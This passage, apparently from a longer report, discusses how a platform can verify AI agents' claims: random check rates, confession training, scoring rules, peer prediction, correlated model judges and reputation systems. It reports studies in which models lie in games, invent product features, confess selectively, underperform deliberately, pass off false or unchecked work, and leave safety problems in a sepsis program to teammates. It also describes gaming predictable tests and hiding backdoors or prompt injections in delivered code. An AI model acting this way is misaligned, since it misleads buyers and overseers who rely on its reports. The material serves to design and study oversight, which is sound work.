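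This argument applies best to faults that are easy to point out. A confession that nothing went wrong is as hard to verify as the original work. A model that could predict which faults a checker would miss could admit only the faults the checker would catch. Barak and colleagues found that, after further training, the model's admissions were clearer on most tests but apparently worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

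Some models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. The model admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A platform should therefore give credit for a confession only if it identifies a specific fault that the platform can confirm.

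A marketplace can't copy OpenAI's scheme in full. A model in training can keep the reward for a bad answer because nobody is relying on that answer, but a retailer should not have to pay for a repair that the agent admits is broken. An agent that confesses in a marketplace therefore still loses its fee.

Training that rewards only success leaves admissions of failure largely to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, each time starting from a version that already tended to admit failure. The finished models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another experiment, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations moved the admission rate from 19% to 85%.

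Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers, but the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles. The effect was less clear in larger models, whose problem-solving also varied more. Still, a buyer can't assume that a retrained agent is as candid as the previous version just because it's equally capable.

### Discounting boasts and sharing the fee

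A listener can also reduce g, the gain from a false claim, by trusting unchecked claims less. If unchecked claims earned the coding agent 5 instead of 10, the minimum check rate would fall from 34% to 21%. How much the listener discounts a claim should depend on the agent's own record. If buyers halved every agent's stated success rate, an honest agent that reported 80% would be treated as if it succeeded 40% of the time, and it would soon learn to exaggerate too.

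For stated confidence, the platform can use a scoring rule that makes the true figure the best one to give. The Brier score, which Zhang and colleagues adapt for their own checks, is the standard example. The agent states a probability p that its repair will work, and the platform deducts (p − x)², where x is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is t, the average deduction is

(p − t)² + t(1 − t)

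Suppose the platform deducts the squared difference between an agent's reported chance of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average deduction is smallest when the agent reports its true chance. An agent with a 60% chance of success loses an average of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.33 if it says 90%. The platform has to scale the deduction so that the extra loss from an inflated figure outweighs the gain from the extra work it would win.

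The Brier score also penalises understatement, which people usually forgive. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer will be angry with a dealer who promised 30, but not with one who said 10. A platform has more reason to care about understatement, because buyers can't compare agents that understate their chances by different amounts.

Sharing the fee across a team reduces the motive to exaggerate, much as sharing meat does in a camp. Suppose four agents split the fee of 10 equally, and an agent caught lying bears the loss of 19 alone. That agent now gains 2.5 from a false claim, and the minimum check rate falls to 12%. If the team shares the loss as well, the rate returns to 34%, though teammates then have a reason to check one another.

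Sharing also weakens the motive to work. Suppose extra effort costs an agent 3 and raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. An agent working alone gains an average of 5 from the effort, so the effort is worth making. In the team it gains only 1.25, so it will do less and rely on the others to do more. The Aché deal with this by warning boys that those who don't hunt won't be fed. A platform could pay part of the fee for each agent's own confirmed work and share the rest.

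### Whether trained models respond to penalties

These calculations all assume the agent seeks profit, but a language model doesn't receive the fee, and its behaviour comes mostly from training before it joined the platform. It may also lie when it gains nothing. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models playing a game about shared resources announced their next moves. 44% of the announcements were false when the rules did not permit lying, compared with 65% when they did. These figures include threats that a model didn't carry out, so in some cases the model may have changed its plan.

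Models can follow incentives when they are spelled out. Zhang and colleagues had five commercial models choose among ready-made reports. When each report came with its expected payoff, the models nearly always picked the one with the highest payoff, whether or not it was honest. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the checking rule. Picking the largest number from a list is easy, and real platforms don't provide such a list.

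The simulated merchants had to learn from experience. When Yang, Wang and colleagues told them to win at all costs but be honest, between 43% and 93% of the features the merchants added were false, depending on the model and the wording. The penalty alone barely changed this. The merchants improved when a fall in reputation also triggered a prompt to reconsider what might have caused it. The prompt didn't mention honesty, and a neutral prompt sent at the same times had no effect.

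When the merchants kept the note in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without the note in memory, they started inventing features again once their reputations recovered. Explaining the penalty in every round changed the reasons the merchants gave, but about half of their added features were still false. The models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, but a platform can still easily tell an agent when and why its reputation has fallen.

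Trained models may also respond differently to rare, heavy penalties than to frequent, light ones. In the honesty condition, a platform can halve its checks if it makes L large enough. Gary Becker's economic theory of deterrence likewise predicts that a fine of 100 imposed one time in 100 deters as well as a fine of 10 imposed one time in 10. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using small models during reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The models could earn undeserved reward from an automatic scorer with blind spots, but better scorers checked at random and fined them for it.

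The share of comparisons that the models' answers won rose by about four percentage points when the check rate went from 2% to 20% and the average fine stayed the same. Rare checks with large fines were barely better than no checks, probably because a model learns little from a penalty it almost never receives. Designers should therefore not rely on huge fines to make up for infrequent checks.

Training for honesty had mixed results in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). One method reduced deception from 51% to 40%, and the others had no clear effect. Training on conversations graded for deception also made the remaining lies more convincing. In the control condition, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to more than 75%, even when the aim was to make the model honest.

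Penalties can still work through the operator, which does care about money. A firm that loses customers whenever its agent lies has a reason to change the agent's instructions or replace its model. The platform has to report every failed check to the operator directly, since the agent may not pass it on. The operator will react more slowly than the agent trades, so the platform may need to limit how many new jobs an agent can accept after a failed check.

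## Choosing what to verify, how often and by whom

Once a platform has decided how often to check, it must also decide what each check involves. It could run the repaired checkout page on its own machine or ask another agent whether the repair looks finished. A coding agent would find it much easier to fool the other agent than to get a broken page through the platform's own test.

These are the main methods, with those that give the strongest evidence first:

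| Method | Reports it can settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the product | Results | The buyer's time and expertise |
| Repeating the work | Results that come out the same each time | About as much computing as the original job |
| Logs and cryptographic attestation | Conduct | A machine that the claimant can't tamper with |
| Independent witnesses | Conduct and results | A fee, and access to private data |
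| Comparing separate reports | Anything that several agents observed | Several answers instead of one |
| Peer prediction | Opinions that nobody can test | Payments to the reporters |

A long run of checked results can also show whether an agent's reports about its ability and confidence are accurate, but no method can check a promise in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests having a hired agent deposit money before it starts and lose the deposit if a dispute goes against it. The deposit gives the agent a reason to keep its promise, but is not evidence that it will. The paper proposes a design for how agents should hire other agents and does not test it experimentally.

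### Inspecting the product and repeating the work

The retailer has to use the repaired page anyway, much as a forager party has to fetch the meat, so inspecting it often takes little extra effort. Inspection works best if the buyer decides on the tests before hiring anyone. In what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, the buyer keeps splitting a job until each part has a result that someone can check, for example with an automated test or a formal proof. The retailer might split "make the checkout page work abroad" into accepting 40 sample addresses, taking a test payment in each currency, and leaving all other files unchanged. Keeping some of the addresses secret would prevent the coding agent from tailoring the repair to them. *DelegateEval* (2026), a method for evaluating platforms where personal agents offer services, also checks whether each task gives a result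 that others can verify independently.

Inspection misses any fault that the tests don't reach. A dishonest agent could deliver a page that works but contains a backdoor, a hidden weakness it can exploit later. If a language model does the inspecting, the product may also contain a prompt injection, such as a code comment with instructions to approve the work. Running the code is safer than asking a model to read it.

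When a report describes a calculation, the buyer's agent can check it by repeating part of the work. Suppose an agent analyses the retailer's orders from 50 countries and reports how often the address form failed in each. Repeating the analysis on the same records for ten countries chosen at random takes a fifth of the computing. If the agent invented the figures for ten countries, this check has a 92% chance of exposing at least one invention. If the agent invented only one figure, the chance is 20%. Repeating the work is less useful for the checkout repair, because a coding agent will probably write different code the second time.

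The agent can also attach a cryptographic proof that a particular program, run on particular data, gave the reported output. The buyer can check the proof quickly and without seeing the data, which helps if the data are private. Producing the proof takes extra time and computing power, so Tomašev and colleagues would reserve such methods for important tasks. The proof doesn't show that the program was the right one to run, so an agent could prove that it ran a useless test.

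### Logs, attestation and witnesses

To check whether the coding agent copied customer records, the platform needs a log that the agent can't edit. The simplest arrangement is for the platform to provide the machine and record every command itself.

An operator that wants to use its own machine can run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the computer that even the machine's owner can't easily alter. Before handing over sensitive data, the buyer can check the environment's attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. Operators can also publish progress records to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

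A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may have been false from the start. If the coding agent writes its own log, cryptography protects the false entries from alteration as well as the true ones. A log also covers only the machine that produced it, so an agent could copy the records elsewhere and misuse them there. Logs of a model's written reasoning are weaker evidence than logs of its commands, because the reasoning does not always match what the model is computing.

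A buyer that lacks the expertise or permission to check a report itself can hire an auditor, such as a specialist agent or a human expert. For example, an auditor could check whether the coding firm deleted the customer records. The buyer or the platform should choose the auditor, because one that depends on the coding firm for business has a reason to please it.

To limit the expense, Tomašev and colleagues propose treating work as successful unless the buyer objects within a fixed period. To object, the buyer must put up a deposit matching the agent's. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. Honest work then costs little to process, but only the jobs that buyers inspect get checked, and few buyers will risk a deposit over a tiny purchase.

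When nobody kept a record, the platform can ask several agents separately what they saw. If three customers' agents each say the coding agent stopped responding at noon, and they haven't been in contact with each other, it probably did. This check takes little effort, but it depends on the witnesses having separate sources and not tending to make the same mistakes.

### Paying reporters to predict one another

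Some things can't be tested, such as whether the coding agent explained its changes clearly. The platform can ask customers' agents for their opinions, but those agents gain nothing by forming an opinion carefully or reporting it honestly. Peer prediction pays each reporter according to how well its answer predicts someone else's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) shows how to set the payments so that a reporter who expects others to be honest does best by being honest too.

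The worked example has two types of product, which could equally be two types of coding agent. Half the agents are good and half are mediocre. Customers have a good experience with 85% of jobs by good agents and 45% of jobs by mediocre ones, so 65% of all experiences are good.

Suppose the platform paid two customers of the same agent whenever their answers matched. A customer who has a bad experience should suspect that the agent is mediocre, but there is still a 54% chance that the other customer had a good experience. The first customer would therefore earn more by reporting "good".

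Miller and colleagues avoid this by having the platform turn each report into a forecast. If a customer reports "good", the platform calculates a 71% chance that another customer will also report "good". If the customer reports "bad", the figure is 54%. The platform then looks at the other customer's actual report and gives the first customer a score of ln p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to that report. If the other customer is honest, the average scores are:

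| Customer's experience | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The bottom-right figure, for example, is 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46. Honest reports score higher in both rows. All the scores are negative, but the platform can add a fixed amount to each so that nobody has to pay.

Honest customers score −0.63 on average. If every customer reports "good" regardless of its experience, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, because the forecast based on a "good" report gives a 71% chance that the other customer also reports "good". A customer that reported "bad" instead would score ln 0.54, or −0.62. No customer can gain by changing its answer alone, so this is an equilibrium, and every customer scores higher in it than under honest reporting. The platform then pays for reports that contain no information, and mediocre agents get perfect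 records.

Miller and colleagues suggest having the reporting customers fund one another's payments. The payments then always total zero, so the customers can't all profit by giving the same answer. Customers that always report "good" still save the effort of judging. The platform can also pick the comparison customer at random after the reports are in, and send an outside expert when the pattern of answers looks suspicious.

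Another weakness of the method is that the platform must know the percentages in advance, perhaps from past ratings. Miller and colleagues also warn that it may fail for ratings of sellers, because when a seller varies its service, one customer's experience no longer helps predict the next customer's. A coding agent could easily work harder for some customers than for others.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of customers report that an agent hid a mistake, but customers predicted 10% on average. That answer scores well even though most customers disagree with it, so customers have no reason to lie just because they hold a minority view. The platform doesn't need to know the percentages in advance. The original method guarantees an honest equilibrium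 only with an unlimited number of respondents, but later versions work with small groups.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. If everyone grades on length, they agree perfectly without reading anything. Gao and colleagues proved that a scheme that relies on reports alone and doesn't know beforehand how opinions are distributed can't guarantee that honest grading always earns everyone the highest reward. Customers' agents could likewise grade a coding agent on how polished its final message looks.

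People reported honestly in some experiments but gave uninformative answers in another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models, scoring a model by how much its answer helps others predict a third model's answer. It reports that the method resists deception by strong models. However, models that share a misconception could still predict one another well.

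Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a game in which several agents verify a result and those in the majority share a reward. This rewards agreement, so it has the flaw Miller and colleagues set out to avoid.

### Random checks and predictable ones

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme when a trusted evaluator is available. A teaching assistant grades a random selection of the essays, and the students who graded those essays earn more the closer their grades are to the assistant's. Students get a fixed reward for grading any other essay. Honest grading is then the best choice whatever the other students do. They proved that the assistant has to grade fewer essays under this scheme than when such checks are combined with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. They also used the scheme in a large class over three years, and it worked well.

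*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favorable to peer prediction. It measures a scheme by the share of tasks a platform would have to check to do equally well. A scheme with a value of 0.3 does as well as checking 30% of tasks, which could save a lot of work where each check needs an expert. Random checks are still the better choice for claims that a platform can test easily, such as whether a repair works.

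The checks have to be unpredictable. Suppose the platform checks every second job, well above the 34% that was enough in the earlier example. An agent that notices the pattern can lie about all the unchecked jobs and never lose anything.

An agent can also exploit a predictable test. If the platform always submits the same ten addresses, the coding agent can make the page accept only those ten. If the same model always does the checking, the agent can learn what that model overlooks. The platform should vary its tests and checkers as well as the jobs it selects, and its test orders should look like ordinary customers' orders.

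### Checking more where more is at stake

A platform can save money by checking valuable jobs more often. For an agent that loses nothing by admitting failure, the earlier formula gives a minimum check rate of g / (g + L). With L, the loss from being caught, still at 19, the rate rises with the gain g:

| Gain from a false claim | Minimum check rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 40 | 68% |

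Suppose an agent does 90 small jobs a month with a gain of 2 each and 10 large ones with a gain of 40 each. A single checking rate for all jobs would have to be 68%, or 68 checks a month. With separate rates for small and large jobs, about 15 checks are enough.

These rates assume that the agent finishes one job and faces a possible check before it reports on the next. An agent that reports on 20 small jobs at once could lie about all of them. The platform would have an 86% chance of catching it, but the agent can lose its future business only once. It would gain an average of 36 from the unchecked lies and lose an average of 16 in future business, so lying would be profitable. The platform can prevent this by holding all 20 fees until it has finished checking and paying none of them if it finds a lie. An agent that lied about all 20 jobs would then lose an average of 11 overall.

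A false report can also harm the buyer much more than it benefits the agent. Falsely claiming to have deleted customer records may save the coding agent a few seconds but expose the retailer to a lawsuit. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore have buyers consider how serious a failure would be and whether it could be undone. A payment or a database deletion may be harder to reverse than a mistake in a draft email.

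Tomašev and colleagues also want mandatory checks for some types of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data, because agents that skip expensive checks could otherwise undercut those that don't. They propose a minimum standard for everyone, because if only wealthy customers can afford checking, the others will bear most of the risk.

### How much ten witnesses are worth

A platform that can't test a claim might ask ten agents to judge it. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each witness's error has variance σ² and any two witnesses' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n witnesses is

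σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent witnesses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent witnesses that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, ten witnesses count as about 1.6 independent ones. A hundred would count as 1.66, and no number of witnesses could count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.67.

Copies of the same model are especially unreliable for checking each other's reports. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took trivia questions that two models had answered wrongly and sampled three more answers to each from the model that made the error. All three supported the mistake for four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of a Claude Sonnet model's eight. The samples are small, but they show how asking again can change the wording without correcting the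 misconception.

Different models share many mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping.

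| Panel | Average correlation | Number of judges | Independent judges they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |

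When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same individual accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

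The same problem appears on legal questions with definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

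Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Models used as judges also overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

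Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% on the same questions for the three leading models from different companies, so more independence is of limited use if the extra judges are often wrong.

Panels can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between separately trained models can verify an answer if their errors differ enough. A platform can test this by giving its judges jobs it has already checked and counting the mistakes they share. It could also give each judge different evidence. One could run the hidden tests, another read the command log, and a third try to buy something from the page. Even if all three run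 on the same model, they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Who checks when agents work in a team

Adding agents can also lead each one to check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The team members shared one goal, so conflicting interests can't explain the differences.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents gave up. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

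With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 with two less capable models.

Another model read the agents' records to find out why. Mythos Preview's teams were less likely to test the finished program on real patient data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did. Some agents left a problem to a colleague or argued that it didn't need fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to leave problems to others. Across all five models, differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap.

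That figure doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap, because the researchers did not control which teams tested their work. The explanation was also weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Teams did worse there too, but the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

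The obvious remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the coding agents review one another, giving each one a dedicated reviewer, having the manager review everything, and telling the reviewers to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, even telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't help enough.

The most effective approach was naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Doing both brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and closed most of the gap on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6. The safety lead made teams test more. The written requirements had almost no effect on testing and seem to have worked by making each agent more cautious.

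All the agents were Claude models, and the experiment measured the safety of what they built rather than the honesty of their reports. Still, if a retailer's purchasing, accounting and website agents could all test the repaired page, the retailer should not assume that one of them will. It should assign the test to one agent and let that agent withhold the fee.

### Checking work that agents pass on

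The same difficulty can arise between companies. The retailer's agent might hire a coding agent, which then hires a translation agent for the foreign address forms. The retailer has no contract with the translation agent and may not know it exists.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the agent it hired. The coding agent checks the translations, signs a report on them, and passes the report on with its own work. The retailer's agent then has to check both the coding agent's work and whether the coding agent checked the translations properly. An outside body could certify the coding agent's checking methods.

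When each agent in a supply chain reports on the next, the retailer doesn't have to inspect every supplier, but errors can accumulate. If there are three links, each report is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, all three reports will be right only 73% of the time, even if every report has a valid signature.

Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to answer to its customer for everything it passes on. If the translations are wrong, the retailer claims against the coding agent, which can claim against the translator. In a long chain, they would add points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for all work below it or stop and ask the person at the top for new authorization.

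Responsibility gives the coding agent a reason to check, but the agent could still sign reports without checking and hope that nothing goes wrong. The retailer could guard against this by reserving the right to inspect randomly chosen translations itself. The coding agent's operator may object because inspections could reveal its supplier to the retailer, which might then hire the supplier directly.

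## Tying a reputation to an identity and keeping the record

When a platform catches a coding agent in a false report, it has to choose which identity to record the failed check against. That could be the copy of the program that did the job, the model behind it, the particular combination of model, instructions and tools, or the company that runs the agent. The next customer will learn of the false report only if the chosen identity still exists by then.

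### What the reputation belongs to

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate these levels because they last for different lengths of time. A running instance may exist for a single task, and an operator can run thousands of instances of one configuration at once. The operator can change the configuration whenever it likes. A model stays the same until its developer retrains it, but anyone who has the model can copy it. Each choice causes different problems:

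| Reputation belongs to | Model is updated | Agent is copied | Agent is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Record ends | Each copy starts with no record | Buyer's new instances have no record |
| Model version | New version has no record | Careful and careless operators share one record | Record ignores the new owner's instructions |
| Configuration | Record restarts, or mixes two different programs | Copies share a record, even if only one was checked | New owner gets a good name it didn't earn |
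| Operator | Record survives but describes the old model | One bad copy harms all the operator's agents | Agent loses its own history |

An instance that does one job can have at most one checked report, which is too little to judge it by. A record kept for a whole model grows fastest, but one firm could tell the model to admit skipped tests and another could tell it not to. Buyers also can't easily confirm which model an agent runs on. Developers publish descriptions called model cards, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that these don't prove the deployed model is the one described.

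The configuration is closest to what the buyer deals with, but if every edit to it creates a new agent, an operator can shed a bad record by rewording one instruction. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent whose model has been replaced persists through its identity, memory and code, although the model still shapes what it does. That is a sensible way to decide who owes the retailer a refund, but not to predict how the new model will perform.

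A platform can apply penalties to the operator and record performance by configuration and model version. A new version then starts with an estimate based on the operator's other agents, and its own results gradually replace that estimate. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly recommends an identity that links the operator, network address, software version, payment account, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

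### What a cheap new name does to honesty

Even an operator's record is useless if the operator can drop a bad reputation by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. If a new name costs 2, an agent can't lose more than 2 by being caught, however valuable the old name was. With a gain (g) of 10 from an unchecked lie and a loss (L) of 2, the earlier formula g / (g + L) gives a minimum check rate of 10/12, or about 83%. A new name would have to cost 19 to bring the rate down to the 34% in the earlier example.

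Buyers can discourage name changes by treating newcomers badly. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, drafted in 1999 and published in 2001, Friedman and Resnick show that such treatment is hard to avoid. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's history.

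If names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates, because players can punish whoever cheated in the last round. But a player who can change names at will can cheat and return as a newcomer. The players could agree to distrust newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated, but in a large group someone defects by mistake almost every round, so newcomers would almost always be distrusted. The remaining solution is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who are allowed to defect against them some of the time.

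If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff is then about

1 − α / (2 − α)

When a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff per round is 0.947, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Over its whole stay, each player loses about half of what one round of cooperation pays. The loss is small for players who stay a long time, but it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

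A new coding agent could earn trust by working at a discount. If newcomers have to give up 8 in discounts before buyers trust them, abandoning an established name costs 10 in total, and the minimum check rate falls from 83% to 50%. In Friedman and Resnick's model, such transfers are more efficient than restricting newcomers to low stakes, because established players gain part of what newcomers lose. But small jobs limit a buyer's loss if the newcomer cheats.

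An agent with a good reputation may still exploit it by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can keep working honestly or cheat once and restart with a damaged reputation. A better reputation gives the agent more future business to lose, but also attracts more money that it could take at once. A platform should therefore limit the total value of an agent's unfinished jobs, even if its record is excellent.

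### One operator with many names

An operator can also run many identities at once that pose as independent agents, which is called a Sybil attack. A coding firm could invent a hundred customers to praise its agent, or send a buyer three bids that appear to compete but all come from the firm.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that large networks can't reliably stop one party from posing as many without a central authority that vouches for each participant's identity. A participant could try to check that two identities are separate by giving them tasks that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. But an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a thousand participants. The tests must also be simultaneous, or the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one. Asking existing members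 to vouch for new ones fails too. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes.

Several remedies make whitewashing or Sybil attacks harder, but each has a cost.

**Fees and deposits.** In the example above, adding a deposit of 17 to the price of 2 would raise the cost of abandoning a name to 19. Friedman and Resnick warn that a fee can keep out honest players with little money yet be too small to deter rich players. Unlike an entry fee, a deposit requires someone to decide when an agent forfeits it. Gatta and colleagues add that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can reduce the effort an agent puts into it.

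**Verified operators.** The platform can require proof of who runs each agent. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this kind of certification as the most commonly cited solution, but notes that checking identities by hand is slow and expensive, and that the authority has to find and cancel stolen identities. A company could also get several verified identities by registering subsidiaries.

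An operator can be verified without revealing their name to everyone. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that certifies one permanent pseudonym per person in each market. They compare the method to a sealed envelope containing carbon paper and the person's chosen pseudonym. The intermediary checks that it hasn't served this person before, then signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym. Encryption can do this electronically. However, the intermediary would be a monopoly, and someone could still borrow another person's identity. A retailer with a legal claim would also need a way to identify the operator.

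**Entry limits.** A platform can cap how many agents an operator registers per day or in total. This inconveniences large honest firms and works only if the platform can recognise returning operators. Tests that check whether a user is human don't help when the honest users are programs.

**Trust that starts from known parties.** Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a scoring method for networks where people swap files. Each participant divides one unit of trust among those who have given it good files. A participant's score is the trust it receives, with each contribution weighted by the giver's own score. The calculation is

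t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where t is the list of scores, C records how each participant divides its trust, and p is a list of participants whom the designers trusted from the start. A fixed share a of all trust goes to the participants in p at every step.

Suppose a is 20% and a ring of fake agents gives all its trust to its own members. If outsiders give the ring no trust, its total score is zero. If outsiders give it 1% of their trust, its total score is 0.8 × 0.01 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 4%. Adding fake agents to the ring doesn't change its total score unless they win trust from outsiders.

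In simulations where 40% of participants were malicious, EigenTrust reduced the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. In the most effective attack, some malicious participants supplied good files to earn trust and passed it to others who supplied fakes. With 500 good uploads, the attackers got about 5,000 fake files accepted, twice as many as when each one mixed good and fake files.

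EigenTrust also favours established participants. When downloaders always chose the source with the highest score, one participant served almost all the downloads. Kamvar and colleagues instead made the chance of selection proportional to the score and reserved a 10% chance for participants with no trust. If new names are easy to create, an attacker can use many fake participants to take up that 10% and crowd out honest newcomers. A dishonest agent on the starting list could also pass trust to others.

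### What to put in the record

For each report it checks, a platform should store:

- the exact claim, and whether it concerns ability, conduct, a result, confidence or an intention
- the operator, configuration and model version
- the value of the job and proof that it took place
- whether the platform chose the report at random or because of a complaint
- who checked it, the evidence and the verdict, including "undecided"
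- any objection from the operator, and what came of it

Only the random checks should count towards an agent's rate of false reports. Otherwise, an agent whose customers complain readily will look worse than one that deceives its customers successfully. The value of each job also matters, because an agent could build a perfect record on tiny repairs and then lie about a large one.

Separate scores for ability and honesty can change which agent a buyer prefers. Suppose agent A repairs 90 pages out of 100 and claims success every time, while agent B repairs 70 and admits its 30 failures. A single score based on finished repairs would rank A higher. But a tenth of A's claims of success are false and none of B's are, so a retailer that can't test the repairs itself may prefer B. The platform should also show how many checks each score is based on.

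### How many checks it takes to judge an agent

Suppose the platform expects 95% of an agent's reports to be honest and wants to detect agents for which the figure is only 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a 95% agent, and wants an 80% chance of flagging an 85% agent. The standard approximation for the number of checked reports is

n = (1.645√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842√(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.95 − 0.85)²

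which gives about 44. If the platform checks 20% of jobs, the agent has to do about 220 jobs first. Telling 95% from 90% takes about 150 checks, or 750 jobs. Like a hunter's campmates, a single customer will rarely see enough results to judge.

The platform could flag any agent with five or more false reports out of 44. This catches 81% of the agents whose reports are true 85% of the time. It also wrongly flags about 7% of the agents whose reports are true 95% of the time, slightly more than planned because the threshold must be a whole number. On a platform with 1,000 of these more accurate agents, about 67 would be flagged. The platform should therefore check flagged agents more before excluding them.

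Old evidence should count for less, because agents change. Kamvar and colleagues report that the auction site eBay counted only the last six months of ratings. Another method is to multiply a report's weight by some number w below 1 each time a newer check arrives. However long the agent works, its record then never holds more information than

(1 + w) / (1 − w)

equally weighted reports. At w = 0.98 this is 99 reports, but at w = 0.95 it is only 39, fewer than the 44 needed. An agent could also push an old lie out of such a record by doing many small jobs quickly. Weighting by date prevents this, though an agent can still wait for the lie to expire. A change of model should reduce the weight of earlier results immediately.

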